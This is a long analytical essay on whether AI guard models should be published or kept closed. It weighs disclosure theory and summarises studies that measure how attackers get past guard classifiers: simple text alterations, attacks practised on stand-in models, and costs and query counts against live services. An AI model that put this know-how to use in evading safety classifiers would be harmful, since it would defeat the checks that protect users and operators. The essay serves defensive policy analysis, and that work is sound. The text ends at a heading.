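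A cipher can meet this requirement because its security depends on a key, a random number that determines how it scrambles a message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone who knew everything about the cipher except the key, and tried a billion billion keys a second, would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. If the key leaks, its owner can pick another at random, and the old key won't decrypt later messages.

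The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) draws the general lesson that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". But unlike an encryption system, a guard model has no separate key that can stay secret after the model is published. Its weights determine which texts it blocks, and publishing the model gives those weights to attackers.

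An operator can add a private threshold, private policy text and further private training to a public guard model. These are the closest substitutes for a secret key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, gives two conditions for such secrets. The defender should be able to generate a new one efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker should learn nothing about it by querying the system.

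Keeping the threshold private gives little protection. The operator can change it quickly, but only within the range that keeps both missed harm and false positives tolerable. If that range runs from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01, there are 21 possible values. An attacker with a copy of the guard could find the threshold from five of the live service's verdicts, because each one can rule out about half of the remaining values. The attacker may not need to know the threshold, because a text that scores well below 0.40 passes at every threshold in that range.

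Policy text offers more variety, and an operator can rewrite it quickly. However, the new text usually has to ban the same things as the old one, so if the guard's verdicts change little when a policy is reworded, the rewrite will barely disrupt an attacker. If the guard behaves like DynaGuard and often keeps its verdict after the relevant rule is removed, keeping the policy secret helps even less, because many verdicts depend mainly on the public weights. An operator can still hide unusual rules and exceptions, although every blocked message reveals something about them.

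Further training looks more promising, because it changes how the guard judges texts. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the added component caught 29% of the unsafe texts that the open guard WildGuard had missed on one dataset. An attacker with only the public version would have wrongly expected those texts to pass. The other 71% would still have got through, and all the texts came from a standard dataset rather than from people trying to evade the guard. Replacing a private version after a leak also takes data, computing time and fresh tests. If the operator retrains it for the same purpose on similar examples, the new version will probably resemble the old one.

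A guard's settings can't be random like a cipher's key, because they determine what the guard blocks, whereas a cipher works equally well with any key. An operator who keeps some of the settings private can make an attacker's copy of the guard less accurate, but not as useless as a cipher without its key.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to test a guard against people who have a copy, but a much weaker reason to publish it. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy had the system, not to hand it over. Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy, but accept that it can make a well-built system harder to attack. A developer could follow the principle by giving its own testers the guard's weights, policy and threshold, and deploying the system only if its other safeguards held up when the testers got past the guard. It could then keep all three private.

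## The conditional view: when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Robert Trager concedes part of David Krueger's case against publishing. He told Nolan that releasing a classifier gives people who want to get past classifiers "an opportunity to learn about how to do that". He still supports release because he thinks determined attackers will succeed anyway, and a free guard model can stop less determined ones.

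This argument could be right about some guards but not others. Researchers in law and AI policy have developed more general versions of this conditional view, in which whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on the circumstances.

Trager's two groups leave out the people in between. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Suppose 10 experts, 90 competent programmers and 900 casual users want to get past a guard. If the experts would succeed and the casual users would fail with or without the published weights, any extra harm from publishing comes from the 90 programmers. Trager's argument is strongest if that middle group is small, or if the weights don't help it much.

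### Swire's model

Peter Swire, an American law professor, started from two contradictory sayings. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships." According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, Swire resolved the conflict by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

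| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The two sayings belong in opposite corners of the table. Publishing a map of a minefield helps the enemy and tells the army that laid it nothing new. Supporters of open-source software assume that attackers would have found a flaw anyway, and that publishing the code improves defences and spreads them to other users. Swire argues that any of these assumptions can be wrong.

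*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, explains what makes secrecy useful. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from the attempt, and can't share what they learn. A defender can recover some of the advantage by moving the pits at random, so that knowing where they used to be doesn't help. Swire suggests that software makers might do something similar by shipping a program in millions of slightly different versions.

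Closed guards only partly meet these conditions. Attackers can easily make many attempts, and one who finds a prompt that works can post it online within minutes, so hiding the guard should achieve little. But attackers are still slowed down when the guard returns only a verdict and the provider bans accounts. Secrecy may protect a guard for some time if its operator monitors it closely, but hardly at all if the operator neglects it.

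Swire treats surveillance differently. An intruder who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing about it, so the camera works just as well the next time. When a guard blocks a prompt, the attacker learns about the guard, as with the pit. A guard that silently flags accounts for staff review is more like the camera, so a developer has a better reason to keep it private, even if both guards are equally accurate.

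Swire's 2004 article also argues that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, its owner can't inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to adopt a fix. These conditions fit a guard that hospitals, forums and small companies might download. A developer screening its own service is closer to the military case, since it can brief its staff in private and order changes to the guard. Under this model, OpenAI could sensibly publish gpt-oss-safeguard and withhold Safety Reasoner, provided that studying the first doesn't teach attackers too much about the second.

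Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argues that Swire underrates how hard it is to estimate what attackers learn from each attack. A defender who guesses too low may expect attackers to need weeks for something they can do much sooner. Swire agreed in the comments that the amount is often hard to estimate. His model ranks it only as high or low, so two people can apply the model to the same guard model and reach opposite conclusions.

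Even in ordinary software, disclosure can help attackers a good deal. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws announced through full disclosure with attacks on flaws announced through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. This counts against the assumption that attackers already know whatever is disclosed. It can't show whether publishing a whole system helps them, because the study compares two ways of announcing a known flaw.

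Whoever decides whether to publish may also have motives other than security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a 2006 follow-up in which Swire separates the security motive for disclosure from the competitive one. A company might publish because an open standard attracts customers, or keep something secret because rivals would copy it, and neither choice is necessarily the best one for security.

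### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. Both sides of that debate borrowed terms from computer security, but they doubted that the comparison was sound. They propose judging a publication by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain more if publication brings new people to the problem, and if an effective fix exists and can spread easily.

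Software flaws often do well on this test because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks do badly because their flaws are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many hotels and offices use, and acknowledged that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of replacing the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed the norms of his own field, computer security.

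Operators can replace a flawed guard model far more easily than a landlord can replace every lock, because they only have to download a new one. But retraining a guard to fix a flaw is less reliable than patching software.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for treating AI differently applies only weakly to guards. They argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop employees from recognising people by their voices. But an evaded guard is software that the operator can replace. Their point about detectors is more relevant. Attackers can often train an AI system against a detector until its output passes, and Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make the detector freely available.

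They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon or that similar work is already public. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for a developer with a new kind of guard, but it is less helpful for one whose guard closely resembles several that people have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw those now.

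Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary, and it covers AI research in general rather than guard models. It also deliberately leaves out benefits other than security, such as the control that small operators gain by running their own filter. Publishing a guard model could therefore be worthwhile even if it slightly reduced security.

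### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, study a problem closer to that of guard models. They consider tools for detecting signs of AI generation or manipulation in video, audio and images. Journalists and small organisations need these tools, but making a detector more accessible also makes it easier to evade. The paper distinguishes five levels of exposure.

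| Level of exposure | What outsiders get | Who can defeat the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly shared trained model | The detector with its weights | Any determined adversary |
| Open access queries | Nearly unlimited queries | Determined adversaries, eventually |
| Public untrained model | A full description without the weights | Those with the skill, data and computing power to rebuild it |
| Controlled access service | Limited queries for approved users | An adversary with the resources of a state |
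| Private use | Nothing, not even the fact that it exists | Hardest to evade on purpose, but it still misses unfamiliar fakes |

Leibowicz and colleagues consider unlimited queries a greater risk than a published design. They calculate that an adversary could defeat a 99.9% accurate detector by submitting, on average, 1,000 variations of one fake. This assumes that nobody bans the account first and that each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, although similar fakes may well fail together. A closed guard that nobody monitors is therefore much more exposed than its owner may think.

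A guard that blocks text in a chatbot can't operate at the most private level, because users see its effects. Leibowicz and colleagues say that acting immediately against a piece of content gives adversaries the strongest signal about what a detector can find. A delayed response that doesn't identify the content gives a weak signal, and aggregate statistics for internal use give none. A chatbot operator usually can't delay, because it has to stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it.

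The paper groups adversaries by their ability to evade detectors. The most capable develop new methods of evasion. Determined adversaries can probe a detector and build working attacks from other people's methods, and the least capable rely on ready-made tools. The paper uses invented characters to show how a method might pass from one group to another. Roberta, a researcher, publishes a way to evade current detectors because she believes that exposing weaknesses leads to better defences. Ophelia, a student who wants to make funny videos, adds Roberta's code to a free video editor. A teenage bully and a small-time propagandist can then evade the same detectors without understanding how the method works.

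If something similar happens with guards, Trager's less determined attackers won't need to study the weights, since someone else can do it for them. Publication would then affect all 900 casual users in the example above, as well as the 90 programmers. But in the story, the bully and the propagandist often don't bother with the new tool because they already use different software. This favours Trager, since it suggests that a guard that stops only lazy people may still stop many.

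Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a "goldilocks exposure", somewhere between secrecy and full publication. If developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances. The best level of exposure depends on the likely adversary, and even strict secrecy may not stop an intelligence agency that can steal or rebuild a detector. The framework is informed judgement, based on three one-hour workshops with ten people from the media, civil society and industry. It does not include measurements of how much more often people evade a detector after its release.

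### A race to find the flaw

A simple probability model with invented numbers can show what must be true for the conditional view to hold. Suppose a guard model has one serious flaw, which attackers find at a rate *a* and defenders find at a rate *d*. If both search independently and at a steady pace, attackers find it first with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), which is 50% when the rates are equal.

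Publishing the guard lets both sides search faster, so it improves the defenders' chance of being first only when it speeds them up by a larger factor than the attackers. If attackers become three times as fast and defenders only twice as fast, the attackers' chance of being first rises to 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders four times as fast, it falls to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

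Finding the flaw first doesn't protect anyone until a repaired guard reaches the services that use it. If this takes a time *T*, attackers can still find the flaw while users wait. Their chance of finding it before the fix arrives becomes

1 − [*d*/(*a* + *d*)] × e^(−*aT*)

where e is about 2.718. The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The last term is the chance that attackers then fail to find it during the delay. The table assumes that, before publication, each side finds such a flaw at a rate of one a year.

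| Case | No delay | One week | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed guard (*a* = 1, *d* = 1) | 50% | 51% | 61% | 82% |
| Published, attackers gain more (*a* = 3, *d* = 2) | 60% | 62% | 81% | 98% |
| Published, defenders gain more (*a* = 2, *d* = 4) | 33% | 36% | 60% | 91% |

Delay hurts a published guard more than a closed one because attackers search faster during it. In the bottom row, publication speeds up defenders twice as much as attackers, but with a delay of about 15 weeks, defenders are no better off than with a closed guard and the same delay. With longer delays, they are worse off.

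The delays are unlikely to be equal in practice. An operator that runs its own closed guard might replace it in a week, while a published fix must be installed by thousands of independent operators. Compared with a closed guard that has a one-week delay, publication in the bottom row reduces the attackers' chance only if the fix reaches users within about eight weeks.

This model simplifies real searches, in which a guard has many flaws and a repair can create new ones. Defenders who release a fix may also show attackers where the old version was weak, which would raise *a* just as operators are deciding whether to update. A developer can use the model to identify which quantities to estimate, but the percentages apply only to the example.

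### Spam filters with public rules

SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter whose rules for recognising spam are public. Spammers can download them and see which features count against a message. SpamAssassin's developers have disagreed in public about how much this matters.

*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one rule that detects a particular format in the hidden structure of an email. It matched 17.5% of the spam in a large collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and none of the legitimate mail. The rule entered the project's public code in May 2004 and stayed about as effective for the next four months. Its effectiveness declined slowly after a full release in September, but it still caught a good share of spam the following May. This rule was chosen to show that some can last, so it is weak evidence about how long a typical rule stays effective.

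Another developer, Loren Wilton, reported a much faster decline. On Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* page, he claimed, without giving data, that a rule posted to the users' mailing list lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within 16 hours. He was puzzled that letting the same spammers download all the existing rules seemed to do no harm. If he was right, a rule's effectiveness depended on whether it came to spammers' attention, since they could have read it anyway.

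Keeping the rules secret might not have helped much. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* describes spammers who began adding random text to their messages. The developers assumed the spammers were targeting open-source filters that recognise repeated messages. They later learned from a spam-sending program's documentation that its makers had added the feature to defeat a similar but secret system at AOL. The spammers had apparently worked out how to evade it by trial and error. AOL's filter was a more valuable target because AOL had far more users, and a popular closed guard may attract attackers for the same reason.

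Delay was a problem here too. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin Rules Project* page records a complaint that new rules reached users only with the next version of the program, by which time they had lost much of their value. The developers responded by distributing rules separately and quickly. One of them, Justin Mason, thought fast updates mattered more than secrecy, though he would still keep some information private to help convict spammers. He also mentioned other techniques but declined to discuss them there.

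Guard models lack some of the advantages that helped SpamAssassin's rules last. Many spammers used pirated sending software that they couldn't update, so they kept sending messages that a public rule would catch. Someone trying to evade a guard can rewrite a prompt immediately. Spammers also need to deliver messages in bulk, whereas one successful prompt may be enough to get dangerous instructions. And SpamAssassin's developers could add or remove a single rule, while a guard's developers may have to retrain the model. The slow decline of one email rule is therefore weak evidence that a published guard would remain effective.

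### Image matching for abuse material

Platforms use image-matching software to find copies of known child-abuse images. The software reduces each image to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known material. The fingerprint should stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the file. Microsoft licenses its system, PhotoDNA, to approved organisations and has not published how it works. Facebook published the code of its system, PDQ, in 2019 so that other platforms could use it.

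A similar Apple system became public without the company choosing to publish it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use a model called NeuralHash to check photos before uploading them to its storage service. Within two weeks a programmer had found a version of NeuralHash in Apple's existing phone software, extracted it and released working code. Other people soon made pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint, which raised the possibility of false matches against innocent users. Apple said that the extracted version wasn't final and that a second, private check on its servers would catch such errors. It postponed the plan in September, after objections mostly about surveillance and privacy, and abandoned it in December 2022.

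There seem to be no public figures on whether offenders evade PDQ more often than PhotoDNA, so comparing the two can't show how much publishing PDQ helped offenders. NeuralHash is better evidence about secrecy, because Apple had put a copy of the model on every iPhone and one owner extracted it. The same could happen to a closed guard model that runs on a phone, so a company that ships one should plan as if attackers already have the weights.

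A platform that uses image matching can also publish the matching code and withhold the list of fingerprints, which is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than anything a guard model's operator can do. Investigators can add fingerprints of new material without changing the code. A guard model has no such list because it has to judge texts that nobody has seen before.

### Deepfake detectors

Shevlane and Dafoe cite an experiment with Grover, a language model that writes fake news, as evidence against sharing detectors. Grover's developers at the University of Washington published the code and dataset. They first gave the larger models' weights only to researchers who asked, then released them to everyone several months later. When they ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, partly just because the filter had removed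 the easy cases. An attacker with a private copy of a detector or guard model can do the same sorting. The developers found that they could counter this filtering by training the detector on many of the articles that had passed.

Deepfake detectors have struggled even when nobody was trying to evade them. Leibowicz and colleagues report results from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 competition funded by Facebook. Teams developed their detectors on videos that Facebook had made, and the organisers ranked the detectors on videos from real users. The top detector on Facebook's videos fell from about 83% accuracy to 57% on the users' videos, and from first place to 905th. The best detector on the users' videos reached about 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Keeping these detectors secret would not have prevented the drop, because evasion didn't cause it.

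Neither result shows how often people evaded a deepfake detector before and after its publication. But the competition suggests that a developer should test a guard on unfamiliar text before worrying about who has the weights, because publishing a guard that already fails on ordinary traffic sacrifices little protection.

Guards may have better long-term prospects than deepfake detectors. Video generators keep improving, and a perfect fake would contain no artefacts for a detector to find. A harmful prompt, however well disguised, still has to convey the request to the main model, so a guard that understands the request can block it. This advantage shrinks when the main model is much more capable than its guard and can understand disguised requests that the guard can't.

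## Do weights and stand-in models make evasion easier?

The effect of publishing a guard model depends on how much faster attackers find its flaws once they have the weights. In several 2025 studies, attackers sometimes had no weights, sometimes had the weights of a different model, and in one case had the weights of the guard they were attacking. Weights seem to help, but attackers often did well without them. None of these studies changed only the attacker's access, so the size of the advantage is still unclear.

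### Attacks that need no weights

McKenzie and colleagues, who advise developers to restrict access to their safeguards, tested a system they had built around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba. One guard screened the prompts and another the answers. To compare guards fairly, the team adjusted the thresholds until each version of the system refused 15% of a set of harmless queries. Few services could tolerate that many refusals, so the test favoured the defender. An attempt counted as a success only if an AI judge gave the answer the maximum score for harm. But the attacker could try each request 40 times in the main tests and needed to succeed only once.

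The team began with three attack methods published by other researchers, none of which uses a guard's weights or adapts to the guard in front of the model. Many versions of the system still did very badly, and two of the methods had some success against every open-weight guard in the comparison. Keeping those guards' weights secret would have made no difference to these attacks.

The best guard in the comparison was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model with 9 billion parameters. The team used it as a guard by giving it only instructions and some examples, and it outperformed ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model to be a guard. The team also used ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen because a full answer to any of them could cause severe harm. The most effective of the published attack methods never succeeded against the Gemma 2 guards on those requests.

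McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack for this stronger system. They had decision-only access, but they could also tell which safeguard had blocked each attempt. The best of their four finished attacks succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. Developing the four attacks took 507 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about $1,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

The number of queries would probably trouble a real attacker more than the money. The paper's settings imply that the full search needed at least 800,000 verdicts from the target. An attacker whose first run of each stage happened to succeed would still have needed about 25,000. If each query carried a 0.1% chance of a ban, the full search would use up about 800 accounts and the shorter one about 25. The researchers ran the target themselves and nobody was watching for attacks, so their 71% result is evidence of what an attacker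 can do without weights against an operator who doesn't monitor the service. It is much weaker evidence of what an attacker can do against an operator who does.

Attackers can evade some closed guards with far less effort. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues from Lancaster University and the security company Mindgard tested six protection systems, including Azure Prompt Shield, a closed guard that Microsoft offers to developers. They altered 78 jailbreak prompts and 476 prompt injections using simple text changes, which require no access to any model's weights, and automated methods, which they ran with and without the help of an open-weight guard. The table shows the share of texts that Microsoft's guard missed, averaged over the methods of each kind.

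| Version of the text | Jailbreak prompts missed | Prompt injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 10% | about 41% |
| Simple changes, no weights | 60% | 72% |
| Automated methods, no open guard | 13.0% | 63.8% |
| Automated methods, helped by an open guard | 14.6% | 70.0% |

A success here means only that the guard missed the text, not that a main model would then have given a harmful answer, so these rates aren't comparable with the 71% above. They come from the paper's April 2025 version. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025), the July revision for a workshop on the security of language models, may report different figures.

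Microsoft's service missed two in five prompt injections before anyone had altered them, which leaves attackers less to gain from altering them. For jailbreak prompts, the simple changes raised the miss rate from about one in ten to six in ten. An attacker who can do that well without weights has little reason to look for them. If Microsoft blocked the simple changes, attackers would have to use harder methods, and weights might help more with those.

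### Practising on another model

McKenzie and colleagues also ran the main search for an attack on a stand-in instead of the target. The stand-in was a similar system guarded by Qwen3 models, while the target was guarded by Gemma 2. When transferred to the target, the attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests, less than half the rate of the direct attack, but it took a small fraction of the resources.

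| | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on | The target | A stand-in with different guards |
| Access while practising | Verdicts, and which safeguard blocked the text | The stand-in's weights and scores |
| Computing time | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |
| Cost at $2 an hour | About $1,000 | About $30 |
| Queries to the target | At least 800,000 | 40 for each harmful request, plus tests to choose the best candidates |
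| Success rate | 71% | 33% |

The stand-in was an ordinary chat model with a short instruction to act as a guard, so anyone could have built it even if no developer had ever released a guard model. The 33% therefore measures a risk that comes from open-weight models in general. Mainly for this reason, these two columns can't be used to measure how much more attackers gain when a developer publishes a guard.

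The direct search also used 34 times as much computing as the transferred one, so the transferred attack's lower success rate could reflect either a smaller search or the difficulty of moving an attack from one model to another. With the same 507 hours of computing, the transferred attack might have succeeded more often against the target, or it might only have become better at fooling the stand-in.

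An attack's success presumably also depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the target. The team deliberately gave the stand-in much simpler instructions than the target, to test whether an attack could carry over to a more complex filter. The two sets of guards also came from different companies. An attacker with a copy of the real guard would avoid both mismatches and should do better than 33%, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

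The 33% may be too high because the researchers, to save time, chose their best candidates by testing them on each of the target's safeguards separately. Few outsiders could do this with a real service, which usually gives them only the combined result. McKenzie and colleagues think an attacker could choose candidates by testing them on the whole system instead, but they didn't try it. Their test therefore doesn't fully support their claim that an attacker needs "no access to the target pipeline".

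The transferred attack would have failed against a guard that reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, as one version of Qwen3Guard does. This would have been true even if the attacker had known everything else about the system. The team warns that screening answers as they appear may create other weaknesses, since users may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the guard stops it.

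Hackett and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of a published guard. They attacked Microsoft's service with the same prompts and automated methods, with and without the help of an open-weight guard. Using the guard raised the average success rate by 1.6 percentage points on jailbreak prompts, or about one of the 78 prompts, and by 6.2 points on prompt injections, or about 30 of the 476 texts. In both cases the simple changes still succeeded more often.

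So the published guard helped the attackers only a little. The study is one of three papers that Zingg and colleagues cite for their cautious claim about access to guardrails, and these figures seem to support their caution. But the attackers used the open guard only as an aid to existing methods, and a team that spent weeks practising on it might have learned more. The result also applies to only one closed guard. It may be weak evidence about a closed guard that closely resembles the public one, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner may resemble gpt-oss-safeguard.

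### How similar the models need to be

A study of hate speech and insults gives some idea of how much similarity matters. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained four small classifiers to recognise toxic text. Two used BERT (110 million parameters) and two used RoBERTa (125 million), both older language models. They trained one classifier of each type on Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments written by people, and the other on ToxiGen, a set of computer-written statements about 13 minority groups.

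The researchers used each classifier's weights to find small wording changes that made it misjudge a text. They gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, an older Meta guard with 8 billion parameters. The transfer rates below count texts that Llama Guard 2 judged correctly before the change but misjudged after it.

| Stand-in | Trained on | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
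| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT | Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |

Evasions transferred several times as often from the ToxiGen classifiers as from the Jigsaw ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to what each model was meant to detect. Llama Guard 2 has a category for hate, which matches ToxiGen well, but no category for ordinary rudeness, which is common in Jigsaw. The type of model mattered less than the match between the two definitions of harm, although evasions transferred better from the BERT versions than from the RoBERTa versions in both cases.

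Of the toxic ToxiGen statements that Llama Guard 2 had caught, between 31% and 42% got past it after the researchers altered them to fool a much smaller model (last column). The paper calls transfer negligible because it never exceeded 15% overall. That is misleading for evasion, because the overall figure includes harmless texts that the attack tried to get flagged as toxic, which doesn't help anyone get past a guard.

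The Jigsaw figures in that column deserve less weight. Llama Guard 2 recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before they were altered, so nearly all would have passed anyway, and the 18.9% and 26.3% are shares of a small number of texts. The low transfer rates partly reflect that the guard was not designed to detect this kind of text, so they don't necessarily show that it is hard to fool.

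These results weaken the case for relying on an unusual guard. The stand-ins were less than a sixtieth of the size of Llama Guard 2 and used a different design, yet a good share of the evasions carried over when the two models had been trained to detect similar things. A guard's purpose is harder to hide than its weights, because most guards have to block hate speech, weapon instructions and sexual content involving children. An attacker can train a small classifier on public examples of at least some of these. As in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, building the stand-ins did not require a published guard.

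But insults and hate speech are easier for an attacker than weapon instructions in one way, because they only have to get past the guard, and changing a word may be enough. An attacker who wants weapon instructions also needs the main model to understand the altered request and answer it usefully. McKenzie and colleagues found that their own attack made the main model's answers worse. Even with the guards switched off, it succeeded less often than one of the older methods.

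### Having the guard itself

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2 using its own weights, and succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen statements, or 80%. Transfer rates on similar texts were 8% to 15%. Having the target's weights probably helps an attacker less than this gap suggests, for two reasons.

The first is the mixture of toxic and harmless texts. On toxic texts alone, the transfer rate would be 31% to 42%. The paper doesn't give a toxic-only rate for the attack with weights, and that rate might be higher or lower than 80%.

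The 80% success rate may also include statements that Llama Guard 2 had misjudged before anyone altered them. The guard got only about 69% of ToxiGen statements right in their original form, so the rate must include some of these errors unless the researchers chose their 2,000 statements from those it had judged correctly. If every statement it had already misjudged counted as a success, the attack changed its verdict on about 72% of the rest. That is still high and well above any of the transfer rates, but the study compared different samples and perhaps different measures of success. It also had no condition in which the attacker could only query the guard, so it can't show how much of the 72% or 80% required access to the weights.

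Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee success either. The same method fooled the BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw with 68% of the texts, but the RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data with only 33%. The two models are almost the same size, and both scored between 78% and 80% on a balanced set of ordinary texts, so an operator looking only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer one. The damage from publishing a guard may therefore depend heavily on which one the developer publishes.

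The paper also reports that attacks reduced all four small classifiers to less than 1% accuracy. But this figure covers only texts that had already fooled the classifier being tested, so it was almost bound to be near zero and makes the attacks look more effective than they were.

Defenders can use the weights too. Furniturewala and Zubiaga examined 1,024 small components inside Llama Guard 2 and found one that contributed heavily to its errors on altered texts. Switching it off raised the guard's accuracy on those texts from 3% to 41%. They didn't measure how many ordinary texts the repaired guard would get wrong, or try a new attack on it. An attacker with the weights could make the same change and look for new ways to evade the repaired guard.

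### The missing experiment

An experiment would settle much of this argument if it gave attackers the same budget with and without one guard's weights and counted how often they succeeded in each case. McKenzie and colleagues were close to running it. Gemma 2 is open-weight, so they could have attacked the target using its own weights, but their two main attacks used either the target's verdicts or the stand-in's weights.

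A good test would need at least three groups of attackers, all facing the same live service. The service would return only its answer or a refusal and would ban suspicious accounts.

- The first group would have only the service.
- The second group would also have any open-weight model and public dataset they liked, but no copy of the guard.
- The third group would have everything the second had, plus the guard's weights.

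The comparison between the last two groups matters most for a developer deciding whether to publish a guard, because attackers can still use every other open model if the guard is withheld. Comparing only the first and third groups would overstate the effect of publishing the guard, because it would include help that attackers could have had anyway. The first group is still useful because it shows how much protection closed access would give against someone who can't or doesn't build a stand-in.

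The operator should use the guard as real companies do, perhaps with a private threshold and its own policy text. Shieldstral would suit this well because it runs on one graphics card and takes its policy from the operator. The testers could also add a fourth group that has the public version of a guard while the service runs a version with further private training. Many operators could adopt that arrangement, and the experiment would show whether the extra training is worth the effort.

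The effect of publishing a guard's weights could depend on the attackers' budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers without the weights succeed on 30% of requests if they can spend $100 and on 70% if they can spend $1,000. With the weights, they succeed on 68% for $100 and 72% for $1,000. Publication would seem to hardly matter in a test at $1,000, but to more than double the success rate in a test at $100. Both results would be correct, but the $100 result would matter more to anyone worried about moderately skilled attackers with little money. The experiment should therefore measure success at several budgets, and count computing time, working hours and lost accounts toward each budget.

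It would also need more prompts than some existing studies have used. Suppose the weights raise success from 13.0% to 14.6%, as Hackett and colleagues found on jailbreak prompts. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 7,300 prompts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 63.8% to 70.0%, they would need about 900. Giving every group the same prompts would reduce both numbers. A few hundred prompts would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

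None of this looks especially expensive. The direct attack by McKenzie and colleagues used about $1,000 of computing at the assumed price of $2 an hour. Ten teams in each of four groups could spend that much for $40,000 in total, although the skilled people would cost considerably more. The testers could also avoid producing dangerous material by using a guard that accepts any written policy. It could be set to block something harmless, such as recipes, and the attackers could try to get recipes past it. But a guard may enforce a made-up rule less well than a rule about weapons, which its training covered thoroughly. A small test with real harmful requests could check whether this is a problem.

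Even a careful experiment would measure only what attackers gain. To show whether publication makes the guard model better or worse over time, it would have to run for months while outside researchers studied the model and the developer released fixes.

### Real attackers

The attackers in all these studies were researchers, but some of their targets were real services. Hackett and colleagues tested a guard that Microsoft sells. McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in the services for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their safeguards one at a time, so their general approach works outside systems built for testing. But finding a weakness doesn't show that criminals use it, and none of these experiments measures how often people practise on a published guard before attacking a live service.

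Operators would find it hard to tell when an attacker has prepared a prompt on a copy of the guard, because they see only the finished prompt. A prompt that works the first time could also have come from an online forum or been a lucky guess. A small number of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that attackers rarely prepare prompts this way.

Investigators might find direct evidence that attackers practised on a public guard, either on a seized computer or in instructions to test prompts on that guard first. An operator could also take successful evasions from its own records and run them through several public guards. If one guard misses nearly all of them while comparable guards catch most, someone may have used that guard to prepare the prompts. This test would be less useful if the operator's own guard is based on that model, because the public version will naturally miss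 the same prompts, whether or not anyone practised on it.

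## Does keeping a guard closed protect it?

A developer who withholds a guard model's weights hopes to keep the guard hard to evade by preventing outsiders from learning how it behaves. Attackers in the experiments above often succeeded without weights, which casts some doubt on this approach. The closed guard with the best public record has held up far better than the guards in those experiments, but it is much less clear how much that record depends on keeping the guard closed.

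### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

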